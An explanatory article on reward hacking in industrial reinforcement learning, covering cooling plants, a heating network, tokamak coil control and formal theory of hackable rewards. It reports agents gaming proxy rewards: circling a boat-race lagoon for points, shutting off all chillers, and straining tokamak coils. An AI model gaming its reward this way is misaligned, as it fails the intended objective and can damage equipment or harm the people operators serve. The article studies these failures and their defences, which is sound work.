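# Reward hacking and exotic solutions in industrial reinforcement learning

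## What is reward hacking, and how does industry use reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. It first became widely known through board and video games. Engineers have since tried it on physical equipment, including building cooling systems, chemical reactors, heating networks and the magnets of a fusion device. Reward hacking is a characteristic failure in which the program earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Trial and error also turns up methods that no engineer had proposed and that work better than the established ones. It can be hard at first to tell such a method from reward hacking.

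### A cooling plant as an example

Chiller plants cool many large buildings. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool water that pumps circulate through the building to absorb heat. Cooling towers outside then release the heat into the air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes two live trials in which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane let an RL program run such a plant. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

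Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, and RL researchers call the learning program the agent. Every five minutes, the agent in these trials received 50 measurements, called observations, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then output 12 values, called actions. Some switched machines on or off. Others were setpoints, which are target values for lower-level equipment to reach, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. An agent's action space is the set of controls available to it, with their ranges. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, which in many systems is a neural network.

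After each five-minute step, the agent received a reward equal to the negative of the energy the plant had used during that step. A step that used 70 kilowatt-hours scored −70, which is better than the −80 for a step that used 80. The formula that calculates the reward is called the reward function.

The agent does not simply chase the best reward in the next step. It maximises the expected value of a sum,

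r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the current step, r₁ that of the next step and so on, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The sum matters because actions have delayed effects. Suppose that running the cooling-tower fans harder costs 5 extra kilowatt-hours now and saves the chillers 2 in each of the following four steps. An agent that looked one step ahead would leave the fans alone. With γ at 1, the sum comes out 3 kilowatt-hours better with the fans turned up. Luo and colleagues in fact set γ to 1 and cut the sum off after a fixed time, partly because facility managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand than discounting.

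Over three months at each site, the agent used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's controller at one and 13 percent less at the other. It kept to the building managers' limits about as well as Trane's did.

### Conventional controllers

Most industrial equipment runs on something much simpler than reinforcement learning. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller compares a sensor reading with its setpoint and adjusts a valve, motor or heater based on the current gap, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes PID as the dominant method for holding process variables at their setpoints. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) attributes its popularity to its having three parameters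 and being easy to tune. A layer above the PID loops picks the setpoints and decides which machines run. In a chiller plant, this layer is usually a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations, which engineers write from experience and basic physics.

Neither layer has a full list of forbidden behaviour. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that a PID controller respects a maximum reactor temperature only indirectly, through good tuning. An engineer who writes "start a second chiller when the load passes 500 tons" doesn't need to add "and do not shut down every chiller on a hot afternoon", because no rule in the sequence would cause that. An RL agent, by contrast, can choose any combination in its action space unless someone has blocked it or penalized it in the reward.

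A simulated chiller plant shows how far that can go. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents the reward

r = 1 / (W/α + 1)

where W is the power the plant draws and α is a scaling constant of about 1,000 kilowatts. At 1,000 kilowatts the reward is 0.5, and at zero it reaches its maximum of 1. In the easiest task the agent controls only the number of chillers, and there is no temperature limit. The optimal policy is to run no chillers at all. All three RL algorithms learned this within about 100 training steps when the choice was between zero chillers and one. The researchers meant the task as a warm-up and knew the answer in advance, so nobody was fooled, but in a real building the same reward would turn off the cooling. Once they added a limit on the water temperature and ruled out running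 no chillers, the best policy became one or two chillers depending on the weather.

Such a limit is a constraint, which must hold no matter how much reward the agent could gain by breaking it. Luo and colleagues slowly arrived at 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings for the two live plants. Facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down everything that would make one unacceptable. Much of their domain knowledge, the things that engineers and operators know about a plant, had never been put into rules. At some moments the written constraints contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. At others the old Sequence of Operations did things that the constraints forbade the agent to do, and the engineers had to relax the constraints.

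### Reward hacking and exotic solutions

The intended objective is what designers and operators want, including what they never wrote down. A proxy reward is a reward function that stands in for this objective but captures only part of it. For example, energy use is a proxy for how well a building's cooling is run. Reward hacking means gaining high reward in ways that fail the intended objective. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Theorists have since defined the idea mathematically. Reward hacking does not require intent, though the word "hacking" may suggest it, because the agent has only the reward to guide it.

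The usual example of reward hacking is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that they should finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers there trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. The learning algorithm worked well, in that the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, but the agent repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race.

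An exotic solution is a high-reward strategy that no practitioner would have proposed. Some exotic solutions, like the boat's circling, are reward hacking, but many are improvements. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that an AI system that took over cooling at Google's data centres surprised the operators by using winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. (The paper does not use the term RL, but Luo and colleagues describe their own RL algorithm as similar.) In the later trials, the agent sometimes made the water that carries heat from the chillers to the towers colder than the Sequence of Operations would have. This used more power in the towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

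Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable surprises on one spectrum and say that there is no objective way to separate them. That seems right if the reward is the only evidence, since both earn a high reward. People with other information may still be able to tell them apart. For example, an operator can check whether the building stayed cool.

### Where the problem comes from

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking to two overlapping sources. One is a flawed reward, which lets the agent score well within the rules through behaviour the designers did not want. The boat is their opening example. The other is an environment that permits something its designers assumed impossible, because of a bug, an omission or an unforeseen interaction. In this case, the reward itself may be reasonable.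 A flawed reward needs rewriting, while a permissive environment needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint.

The boundary is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. Even the boat's behavior depended on a lagoon and targets that reappear. On a different course, the same score might have produced ordinary racing, so checking the reward function alone would not have been enough. Similarly, suppose a simulated chiller can start and stop every five minutes without damage, and an agent learns to switch it constantly because that saves a little energy. An engineer could correctly say either that the reward omits the cost of wear or that the simulator omits the wear itself.

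Designers rarely make such assumptions on purpose. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic-optimisation system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. The researchers write that the designers probably never considered the possibility of such flaws.

### How a plant differs from a game

An agent learning a video game can crash its boat ten thousand times without harming anyone, and the game can often run faster than real time. A cooling plant produces only one data point every five minutes, or about 300 a day, and the facility manager in the live trials expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks. The agent cannot try every action in that time, and it must never try some of them, because overheating a critical facility harms people.

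Frequent switching also wears machines out, so Luo and colleagues had to keep each chiller from switching on and off more than once every two hours. This made the decision to stop a chiller much harder than the other decisions, because the agent had to predict whether the remaining chillers could carry the load for the next two hours. The engineers eventually used hand-written rules for that decision instead of the learned model.

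An industrial controller may also have to balance several goals. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) study a heating network in a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, heat storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The researchers judge a controller on operating cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and CO₂ emissions, which partly conflict. A common approach is to combine the goals in a weighted sum. Operating cost is already in money, but somebody must decide how many cents to charge for each degree of missing heat or each extra engine start. In Darmstadt, the existing rule-based controller served as the reference for choosing those weights.

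Designers can also rank the goals. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a chiller controller for an Australian campus. The agent received a large negative reward until it had met each hard constraint in turn, and only then did power consumption count. Frequent switching of chillers carried a smaller penalty. With either approach, the reward function reflects human judgements about what matters more, and any of them can be wrong.

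### From training to a running plant

Because trials on the plant are slow and risky, training usually starts elsewhere, for example in a simulator, a computer model of the plant in which the agent can make its mistakes. Simulation can still be slow. The simulator that Chervonyi and colleagues built needs about ten seconds to compute five minutes of plant time, so a simulated year takes around twelve days.

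The other option is logged data from the plant's past operation. But the Sequence of Operations always does the same thing in the same conditions, so its logs contain little evidence of what other actions would do. Luo and colleagues found that their neural networks often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, regardless of the actions. The ordinary measure of prediction error did not reveal this, so they added tests based on domain knowledge. For example, they took a moment of low load with two chillers running, changed the two to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use fell as an engineer would expect. The combined score on a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

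The next step is to test the agent on the plant itself. In the live trials, the agent and the Sequence of Operations controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load.

Even then, people retain control. Google's system began in 2016 by recommending actions that operators carried out by hand, and took direct control later, after operators complained about the effort. Two separate sets of safety limits screen its actions, and operators can switch back to the old rules at any time. Gamble and Gao also say that the company deliberately restricted the system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Some engineers keep the old controller permanently. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a hybrid of PID and RL, arguing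 that RL can discover good, non-obvious policies but that its final policies are often unstable.

How much of this has reached working plants is easy to overestimate. For data-centre cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers mostly commercial uses such as video recommendation and ride-hailing. There, live comparisons show changes of between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, while simulations and backtests show gains of tens of percent or more. Those are different applications, so the contrast does not measure how much simulators flatter an agent. The Darmstadt heating network allows a more direct comparison, because Lademann and colleagues report the same two controllers in both settings:

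| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Mean running time per start (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the agent had lower costs and emissions than the rules, but it started and stopped the gas-fired units far more often. On the real network, it cost slightly more than the rules and fell short of the target temperature by about three times as much. The real test lasted only three days and the starting conditions differed, so I would not draw strong conclusions from the small differences in cost and emissions.

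The agent also ran the network oddly. In both settings it kept the heat storage permanently active, switching between charging and discharging, and never used the second gas-fired unit. The storage steadied the network by damping temperature swings, but the agent didn't use it to take advantage of changing electricity prices, which is much of the reason for having storage. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of forecasts in the observations, the reward weights and a discount factor that undervalued later savings. They add that operators may be reluctant to accept a controller that behaves so differently from the rules they know.

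## What happened when a learned controller ran the magnets of a fusion device?

An agent that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained to control a fusion device had a ten-thousandth of a second between decisions, compared with five minutes for the agents in the live cooling trials. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, report that their agents held plasmas in a wide range of shapes. An early controller from the same project also held the plasma, but it used some of the machine's coils in a way that strained the structure. The physicists asked the team not to use it again.

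### The machine and the task

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. TCV, the Swiss Plasma Center's research tokamak in Lausanne, has a vessel 1.5 metres high. Each experiment, known as a shot, lasts one or two seconds. Without active control the plasma would touch the wall, lose its energy and damage the vessel.

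Tall, narrow plasmas hold heat better than round ones but are harder to control, because any small vertical displacement grows exponentially. In the most elongated plasma that Degrave and colleagues tested, the growth rate was above 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement nearly triples in 0.7 milliseconds, during which a controller that issues 10,000 commands a second can send about seven.

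TCV's magnets form 19 separately controlled circuits. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) lists two ohmic circuits, 16 poloidal field coils and one circuit inside the vessel for vertical control. The ohmic coils work like the primary winding of a transformer, and a changing current in them drives a current through the plasma. The poloidal field coils mainly shape and position the plasma.

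Engineers usually build a tokamak controller in pieces. They first choose which combination of coils will control each quantity, such as the plasma's height or its current, according to *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk by Tracey (2023), one of the DeepMind researchers. They then calculate a schedule of coil currents in advance and add PID loops to correct errors. Another program estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements during the shot. Engineers have to redo much of this work for a new target shape.

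Once a plasma has formed, the learned controller replaces all of these pieces with one neural network. Every 0.1 milliseconds, the network takes in 92 measurements of magnetic fields and coil currents, and the targets for that moment, and outputs a voltage for each of the 19 circuits. Nobody assigns jobs to the coils, so the agent can use each one for any purpose that raises the reward.

### Training in a simulator

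Time on TCV was too scarce for trial and error. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders at DeepMind, said on the podcast TalkRL in 2023 that after a failed attempt the team might get two or three more that day and then had to wait a week. The agent therefore learned in FGE, a simulator the Swiss researchers already had.

FGE calculates how voltages change the currents in the coils and the metal of the vessel, and what shape the plasma takes when magnetic forces balance its pressure. To limit computation, it leaves out how heat moves through the plasma. The researchers added sensor noise and delays measured on the real machine. For each simulated run, they also drew new values for the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution. The agent could not observe these values directly, so it had to learn a policy that worked across the whole range.

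Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. The finished network then ran on TCV without further training. A conventional controller formed each plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time.

Riedmiller recalled worrying that the agent would find a solution that worked only because the simulator was wrong. This mostly didn't happen. In a demonstration shot that moved, stretched and reshaped the plasma, the boundary's typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.75 centimetres, against a goal of 2. Another agent kept two plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

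### Combining the objectives into one reward

A shot has several objectives at once, such as a target position, a target boundary and a target plasma current. Degrave and colleagues first turned the error on each objective into a score between 0 and 1. Tracey and colleagues give the details of one such conversion. The designer picks an error that counts as good and a larger one that counts as bad, and the score is

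x = 2 / (1 + 19^d), where d = (error − good) / (bad − good),

with a cap at 1. An error equal to "good" scores 1 and an error equal to "bad" scores 0.1. For the plasma's boundary the original settings were 0.5 and 5 centimetres, so an error of 2 centimetres scores about 0.55. The curve is smooth, which means that even a poor early policy earns slightly more when it improves slightly.

The next step combines the scores x₁, x₂ and so on into one reward, also between 0 and 1. One of the formulas that the team used is

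r = Σ wᵢxᵢexp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢexp(αxᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ set the importance of each objective. With α at 0 this is an ordinary weighted average. With a clearly negative α, the worst score dominates. Suppose that two equally weighted objectives score 1.0 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6, but with α at −5 the reward is only 0.21. An agent can't make up for a badly wrong plasma shape by getting the current exactly right.

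The simulation also stopped early if the agent broke certain limits. The agent then received a large negative reward and lost any reward it could have earned in the rest of the run. The limits included a maximum coil current and a minimum edge safety factor, which measures how the magnetic field winds around the ring. The plasma becomes unstable if this factor falls too low.

This design prevents one obvious form of reward hacking, sacrificing one objective for another, but only for objectives and limits that somebody has listed. Degrave and colleagues recommend keeping the list short. They write that a well-designed reward function "will be minimally specified", because that gives the algorithm the most freedom in reaching the goal.

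### Learned-region avoidance

The team knew that FGE represented some conditions poorly. An agent that spent time in those conditions could learn a policy that failed on the real machine. The researchers used extra reward terms and early stopping to discourage the agent from entering those conditions, a technique they call learned-region avoidance.

TCV's power supplies, for example, can stick and deliver no current for an extended period when a coil's current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. The researchers found this hard to model, so they added a reward for keeping coil currents away from zero instead of improving the simulator. Some currents still had to change direction during a shot. The agent learned to command a high voltage at those moments so that the current passed through zero quickly, which prevented sticking on TCV.

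The method takes little effort and worked here, but it relies on people knowing where the simulator is wrong. It also doesn't prevent strategies that the simulator models correctly but operators dislike for other reasons.

### The coils that were meant for something else

Riedmiller said on TalkRL that the physicists had spent years developing their own control system and were skeptical at first that a neural network could match it. Then the first working controller kept the plasma stable for the full two seconds. Riedmiller said it did this with coils that "were not meant to keep the plasma".

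The physicists were surprised that the strategy worked at all. They asked the team not to use it in further experiments because it put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine and they were afraid something would eventually break. Riedmiller mentions no damage. He said a human designing PID loops would never have used the coils that way, but the DeepMind researchers did not know this and so had not told the agent. He described the remedy as "There's a constraint. Do not use the coils in that way," and training then produced a different policy.

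By the definition used here, this was reward hacking. The physicists wanted a stable plasma in a machine that would survive many more shots, but the reward covered only the plasma's stability. The agent was not exploiting an error in its simulator, because the plasma also stayed stable on TCV. A more accurate plasma model would not have ruled the strategy out, because FGE, as the team describes it, calculates currents, magnetic fields and the plasma's shape, none of which shows how much load a support structure can take.

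In a conventional design, engineers would have included the knowledge about mechanical strain when they decided which coils control what, even if nobody wrote it down. Tracey says in the talk that conventional control requires the designer to have domain knowledge, while in RL "domain knowledge is in simulator". Here, the knowledge about strain was in neither the simulator nor the reward.

The team might have picked it up by first training the network to imitate the existing controller. Riedmiller said they never considered this, because they wanted to learn with as little prior knowledge as possible. An imitating network would probably have copied the old controller's choices of coils, including the good ones, but it would also have started out close to what people already did. Riedmiller counted the episode partly as a success because it gave the physicists a new insight, though he did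 not say what the insight was.

### How well documented is the incident?

The main evidence is the recollection of one participant, Riedmiller, in a podcast interview. He did not give a shot number or a strain measurement, or name the coils. Dharna and colleagues retell the story in their collection of anecdotes, but they quote the same interview rather than a second eyewitness.

The two versions also differ in that the interview describes a constraint on how the agent used the coils, while Dharna and colleagues write that the team removed the coils from the agent's action space and then retrained it. Removing a coil altogether would also prevent the agent from using it legitimately. The published controllers command all 19 circuits, except in the two-plasma experiment, for which the team disconnected one coil that it considered unnecessary. That fits a restriction on use better than a permanent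 removal, though the team may have tried removal first. Dharna and colleagues contacted some researchers for extra details, but they do not say whether this detail came from such an exchange.

They also attribute to Riedmiller the remark that RL was "exploiting everything it can to just get that reward", but the host, Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, said it. Riedmiller agreed, answering "Exactly".

Degrave and colleagues describe something similar in a supplementary figure caption, though their paper does not tell the story itself. Without a reward for keeping the currents in the two ohmic coils similar, the agent tended to use a group of poloidal field coils to reproduce the effect of one of the ohmic coils. This was physically possible, but it caused electromagnetic forces on the machine's structures. In later shots, the team added a reward for keeping the two ohmic currents similar.

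The caption and Riedmiller's account may describe the same incident, since both involve an unorthodox use of coils, mechanical loads and a later correction. But neither refers to the other, and Riedmiller spoke of a constraint, whereas the caption describes a reward term, which an agent can in principle trade off against other terms. If the incidents were separate, the project ran into the same kind of problem at least twice. Either way, the caption is the better evidence that learned controllers on TCV loaded the structure in unwanted ways, because the team published it alongside plots of the coil currents.

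The correction remained in use after the early experiments. Tracey and colleagues include an ohmic-coil term in their basic reward, and one of the 92 measurements is the difference between the two ohmic currents, which the network could have calculated from the others.

### Surprises that the team welcomed

Some unexpected behaviour on TCV was useful. In one experiment, the team rewarded an agent only for the plasma's position and current and left its shape open. After taking over, the agent made the plasma rounder. This removed the hardest part of its task, because a round plasma does not have the vertical instability. Degrave and colleagues call the result a good solution.

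The round plasma was a good result because the experiment required only stability. A physicist who wanted to study elongated plasmas but forgot to include elongation in the reward would have got the same plasma and considered it useless.

The other example is the agent's mixed use of coils. Conventional controllers mostly use ohmic coils to drive the plasma's current and poloidal field coils to shape it, but the agent drove the current with varying combinations of both. Degrave and colleagues list this among the behaviours that "hint at further potential capabilities" of learned control. The caption of the figure they cite for it reports the forces on the structure, so the paper also presents this flexibility as a problem that needed an extra reward term.

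I don't think this is a contradiction, because mixing the coils gives a controller more ways to reach a target, and some mixtures are harmless while others load the machine. The plasma measurements alone can't show which mixtures are harmless. The researchers warn that training a controller to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses, does not guarantee that none will happen. A tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions should therefore have a separate protection system, such as a simpler controller that can take over.

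### Better scores in simulation

The first controllers were less precise than physicists wanted. Tracey and colleagues tried to fix this by making the reward stricter. For the simple task of holding a plasma in its existing shape, they changed the boundary errors that counted as good and bad from 0.5 and 5 centimetres to 0 and 2.5. In simulation, the average error fell by 65 percent, from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

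They then tested individual controllers on TCV. The table gives the boundary error in centimetres for an old controller, one trained with updated software, and one that also had the stricter reward.

| Controller | In simulation | On TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated, stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but made it somewhat worse on the machine. For the first two controllers, the real error was about twice the simulated error, and for the third it was almost five times as large. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance in that shot was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned controller performed worse there. With one shot per controller, this remains a guess. They conclude that further gains in simulation would be worth little for this task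 until the simulator matched the machine better.

A harder task, controlling a "snowflake" plasma, had a similar outcome. In this shape, two X-points (places where the boundary's magnetic field lines cross) sit close together and spread the escaping heat over more of the wall. Training with the strict reward from the start mostly failed, because an agent far from the target earned almost nothing and had little indication of how to improve. Training with the lenient reward first and then the strict one worked, and on TCV it cut the X-point error from 3.66 centimetres in an earlier shot to 1.74. But the plasma's vertical oscillations grew, and the shot ended in a disruption 0.58 seconds after the handover.

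Tracey and colleagues also watched for an exploit that their own training method might create. To speed up training, they split a long shot into shorter pieces that different copies of the simulator could run separately, which cut one training run from about 40 hours to about 10. Coil currents started afresh in each piece, so an agent might have learned to ramp them up excessively because the next piece would reset them. The researchers saw no sign of this, apparently because some copies always ran the whole shot, where the currents carried over. A test on TCV also went as expected.

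Riedmiller said that a physicist at TCV had since used a learned controller to produce a new plasma shape for an experiment.

### Other tokamaks

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first use of deep RL for magnetic control on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The reward also scores distances from the target shape and depends mostly on the worst score. A simulated run ends if the plasma is more than 16 centimetres off target.

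In one early shot, the agent held the centre of the plasma in place for three seconds, although it had trained on runs of at most one second. But the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The plasma expanded because its pressure was higher than in the reference case and the agent ran the coils at 15 percent lower total current.

The errors in the plasma's shape more likely came from the training than from the agent saving current at the shape's expense, since the reward included the shape and gave no bonus for low current. The simulated plasmas had no external heating and cooled during each run, while the real one had strong heating. The researchers then kept the simulated temperatures and densities constant within each run and varied them between runs. The next controllers kept the boundary within about 1.5 centimetres of its target, and changes in heating no longer visibly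 moved the plasma's centre. Vertical errors of about 4 centimetres remained at the X-point, which depends on currents at the plasma's edge that the training did not control.

Lower coil effort can also be a real improvement. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, gave an agent the narrower task of keeping the plasma at the right height on a Chinese machine. In a recent series of 251 shots, 38 percent had ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77 percent of those. The agent took over in more than ten shots and kept the plasma stable each time. In seven representative shots, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing PID controller's, and it used the vertical-control coil less. The lower coil use looks like a real improvement because accuracy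 did not suffer, though the agent was in control only for short periods in a small number of shots.

Other groups are working on harder versions of the problem. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) covers control of the plasma's whole magnetic configuration on the same machine, and *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses controlling several quantities at once when the model is unreliable. Xing and colleagues find that most tokamaks, including TCV and DIII-D, still use PID or a close variant for everyday vertical control.

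## Why does maximising a stated reward lead to results nobody wanted?

The coil episode on TCV happened because the reward measured the plasma and ignored the load on the machine. Almost every practical reward omits something, and most omissions look harmless when someone writes the formula. Theorists have worked out when an omission can let the reward rise while the result gets worse, and their answer applies even when the simulator is accurate and the learning algorithm works well.

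### Rewards that count only energy

In the simplest case, Chervonyi and colleagues set no temperature limit, and the best policy was to run no chillers. They had listed three requirements for the reward, which specified how it should vary with power use but did not mention cooling.

In another of their tasks, the agent sets the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, again with no limit on the result. The optimal policy is to choose the highest temperature available, which the researchers list as 75°F (about 24°C), compared with a default of 48°F. Water that warm would do little to cool an office. One of the three learning algorithms settled on a worse-scoring policy in all three runs, which shows that a flaw in a reward can stay hidden when the algorithm is too weak to exploit it.

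### Saving energy by wearing out a chiller

Few engineers would forget about temperature, but wear is easier to overlook. Suppose that a chiller can keep a building comfortable in two ways. In normal running it starts once a day and uses 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In rapid cycling it starts 20 times a day and uses 80 kWh. Each start causes wear that costs as much as 2 kWh of electricity. (The numbers are invented.)

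If the reward is the negative of the energy used, rapid cycling scores −80 and normal running −100, so the agent learns to cycle rapidly. If the reward also subtracts wear, normal running scores −102 and rapid cycling −120, because cycling saves 20 kWh but its 19 extra starts add a wear penalty of 38.

The obvious fix is to penalise the agent for each start. With only these two schedules, the penalty doesn't have to be accurate, because anything above 20/19 (about 1.05) kWh per start makes normal running score higher. But suppose there is also a moderate schedule, with 7 starts and 90 kWh. The table shows each schedule's daily score under four different penalties, the last of which is the true cost of a start.

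| Schedule | Energy (kWh) | Starts | No charge | 1.5 per start | 1.67 per start | 2 per start (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 100 | 1 | −100 | −101.5 | −101.7 | −102 |
| Moderate cycling | 90 | 7 | −90 | −100.5 | −101.7 | −104 |
| Rapid cycling | 80 | 20 | −80 | −110 | −113.3 | −120 |

A charge of 1.5 stops rapid cycling, but the agent then chooses moderate cycling, which is really 2 kWh a day worse than normal running. A charge of 5/3 (about 1.67) gives normal running and moderate cycling the same reward and correctly ranks rapid cycling last. The agent might still pick moderate cycling, the slightly worse of the tied pair, but the reward never scores a worse schedule above a better one.

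### The definition of a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In the table, the reward with no charge and the reward with a charge of 1.5 are each hackable with respect to the true reward. The reward with a charge of 1.67 is unhackable with respect to the true reward, as long as these three schedules are the only options.

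Some omissions are safe in this sense. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner than a lower-scoring one. But if it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

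Ignoring differences in importance can be safe too. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a reward of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward fails, because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) over cleaning the kitchen alone. The simplification looks reasonable in both cases, and telling whether it is safe requires adding up the values.

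### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Two kinds of reward are unhackable. An equivalent reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A trivial reward gives every policy the same total, so it offers no guidance. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable rewards if the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose its actions at random.

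The proof depends on the total reward being linear in how often the agent does each thing:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where the sum runs over every state s and action a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later occasions counting for less if there is a discount. A day's score for the chiller has the same form, since it is a fixed price per kWh times the energy plus a fixed price per start times the number of starts.

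Because of this linearity, an agent that mixes two schedules gets the weighted average of their scores. Suppose the charge is 1.67 per start and the agent can pick its schedule at random each day. If it chooses normal running nine times in ten and rapid cycling otherwise, its average true score is −103.8, slightly better than the −104 of moderate cycling. Its average stated score is −102.8, worse than the −101.7 of moderate cycling. The reward was safe when the agent had to choose one of the three fixed schedules, but it is hackable once the agent can mix them.

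Geometrically, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the frequencies F(s, a), and a reward function is a direction in that space. Moving in that direction raises the total reward, while moving at right angles to it leaves the total unchanged. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step always raises one and lowers the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, so the agent can take that step from any point inside it.

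Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best still contains a solid region. The same is true of the set of policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic.

The policies in a finite set are separate points, so the harmful step may land in a gap where there is no policy. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the points not all lie on one line, as any two points do. With only normal running and rapid cycling to choose from, a charge per start can only rank them correctly, rank them wrongly or make them equal. The third schedule made a partly informative but safe reward possible.

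This suggests that an agent choosing from a short list of approved schedules is easier to make safe than one that sets valves freely. But the theorem about finite sets proves only that some safe simplification exists, and the engineer's formula may not be a safe one.

### How much does hackability matter?

A hackable reward permits a bad trade, but training may not find it, and the trade may do little harm. In the mixed-schedule example, the true scores differ by 0.2 kWh a day, which no operator would notice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing two rewards are hackable isn't enough to tell whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

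Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it also counts cases where a policy scores low on the stated reward but very high on the true one. These cases are mostly harmless, since training is unlikely to find such policies. They give the example of a dishwashing agent, which is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what engineers worry about. The definition starts from a base policy, such as the existing controller. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

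Their definition also explains why bad proxies look good. Designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and choose a measure that works for it. If the old controller starts the chiller once every day, energy use and true cost are perfectly correlated, and a year of logs would make energy look like an ideal measure. But an agent can change the number of starts, which never varied in the logs, and this can break the correlation.

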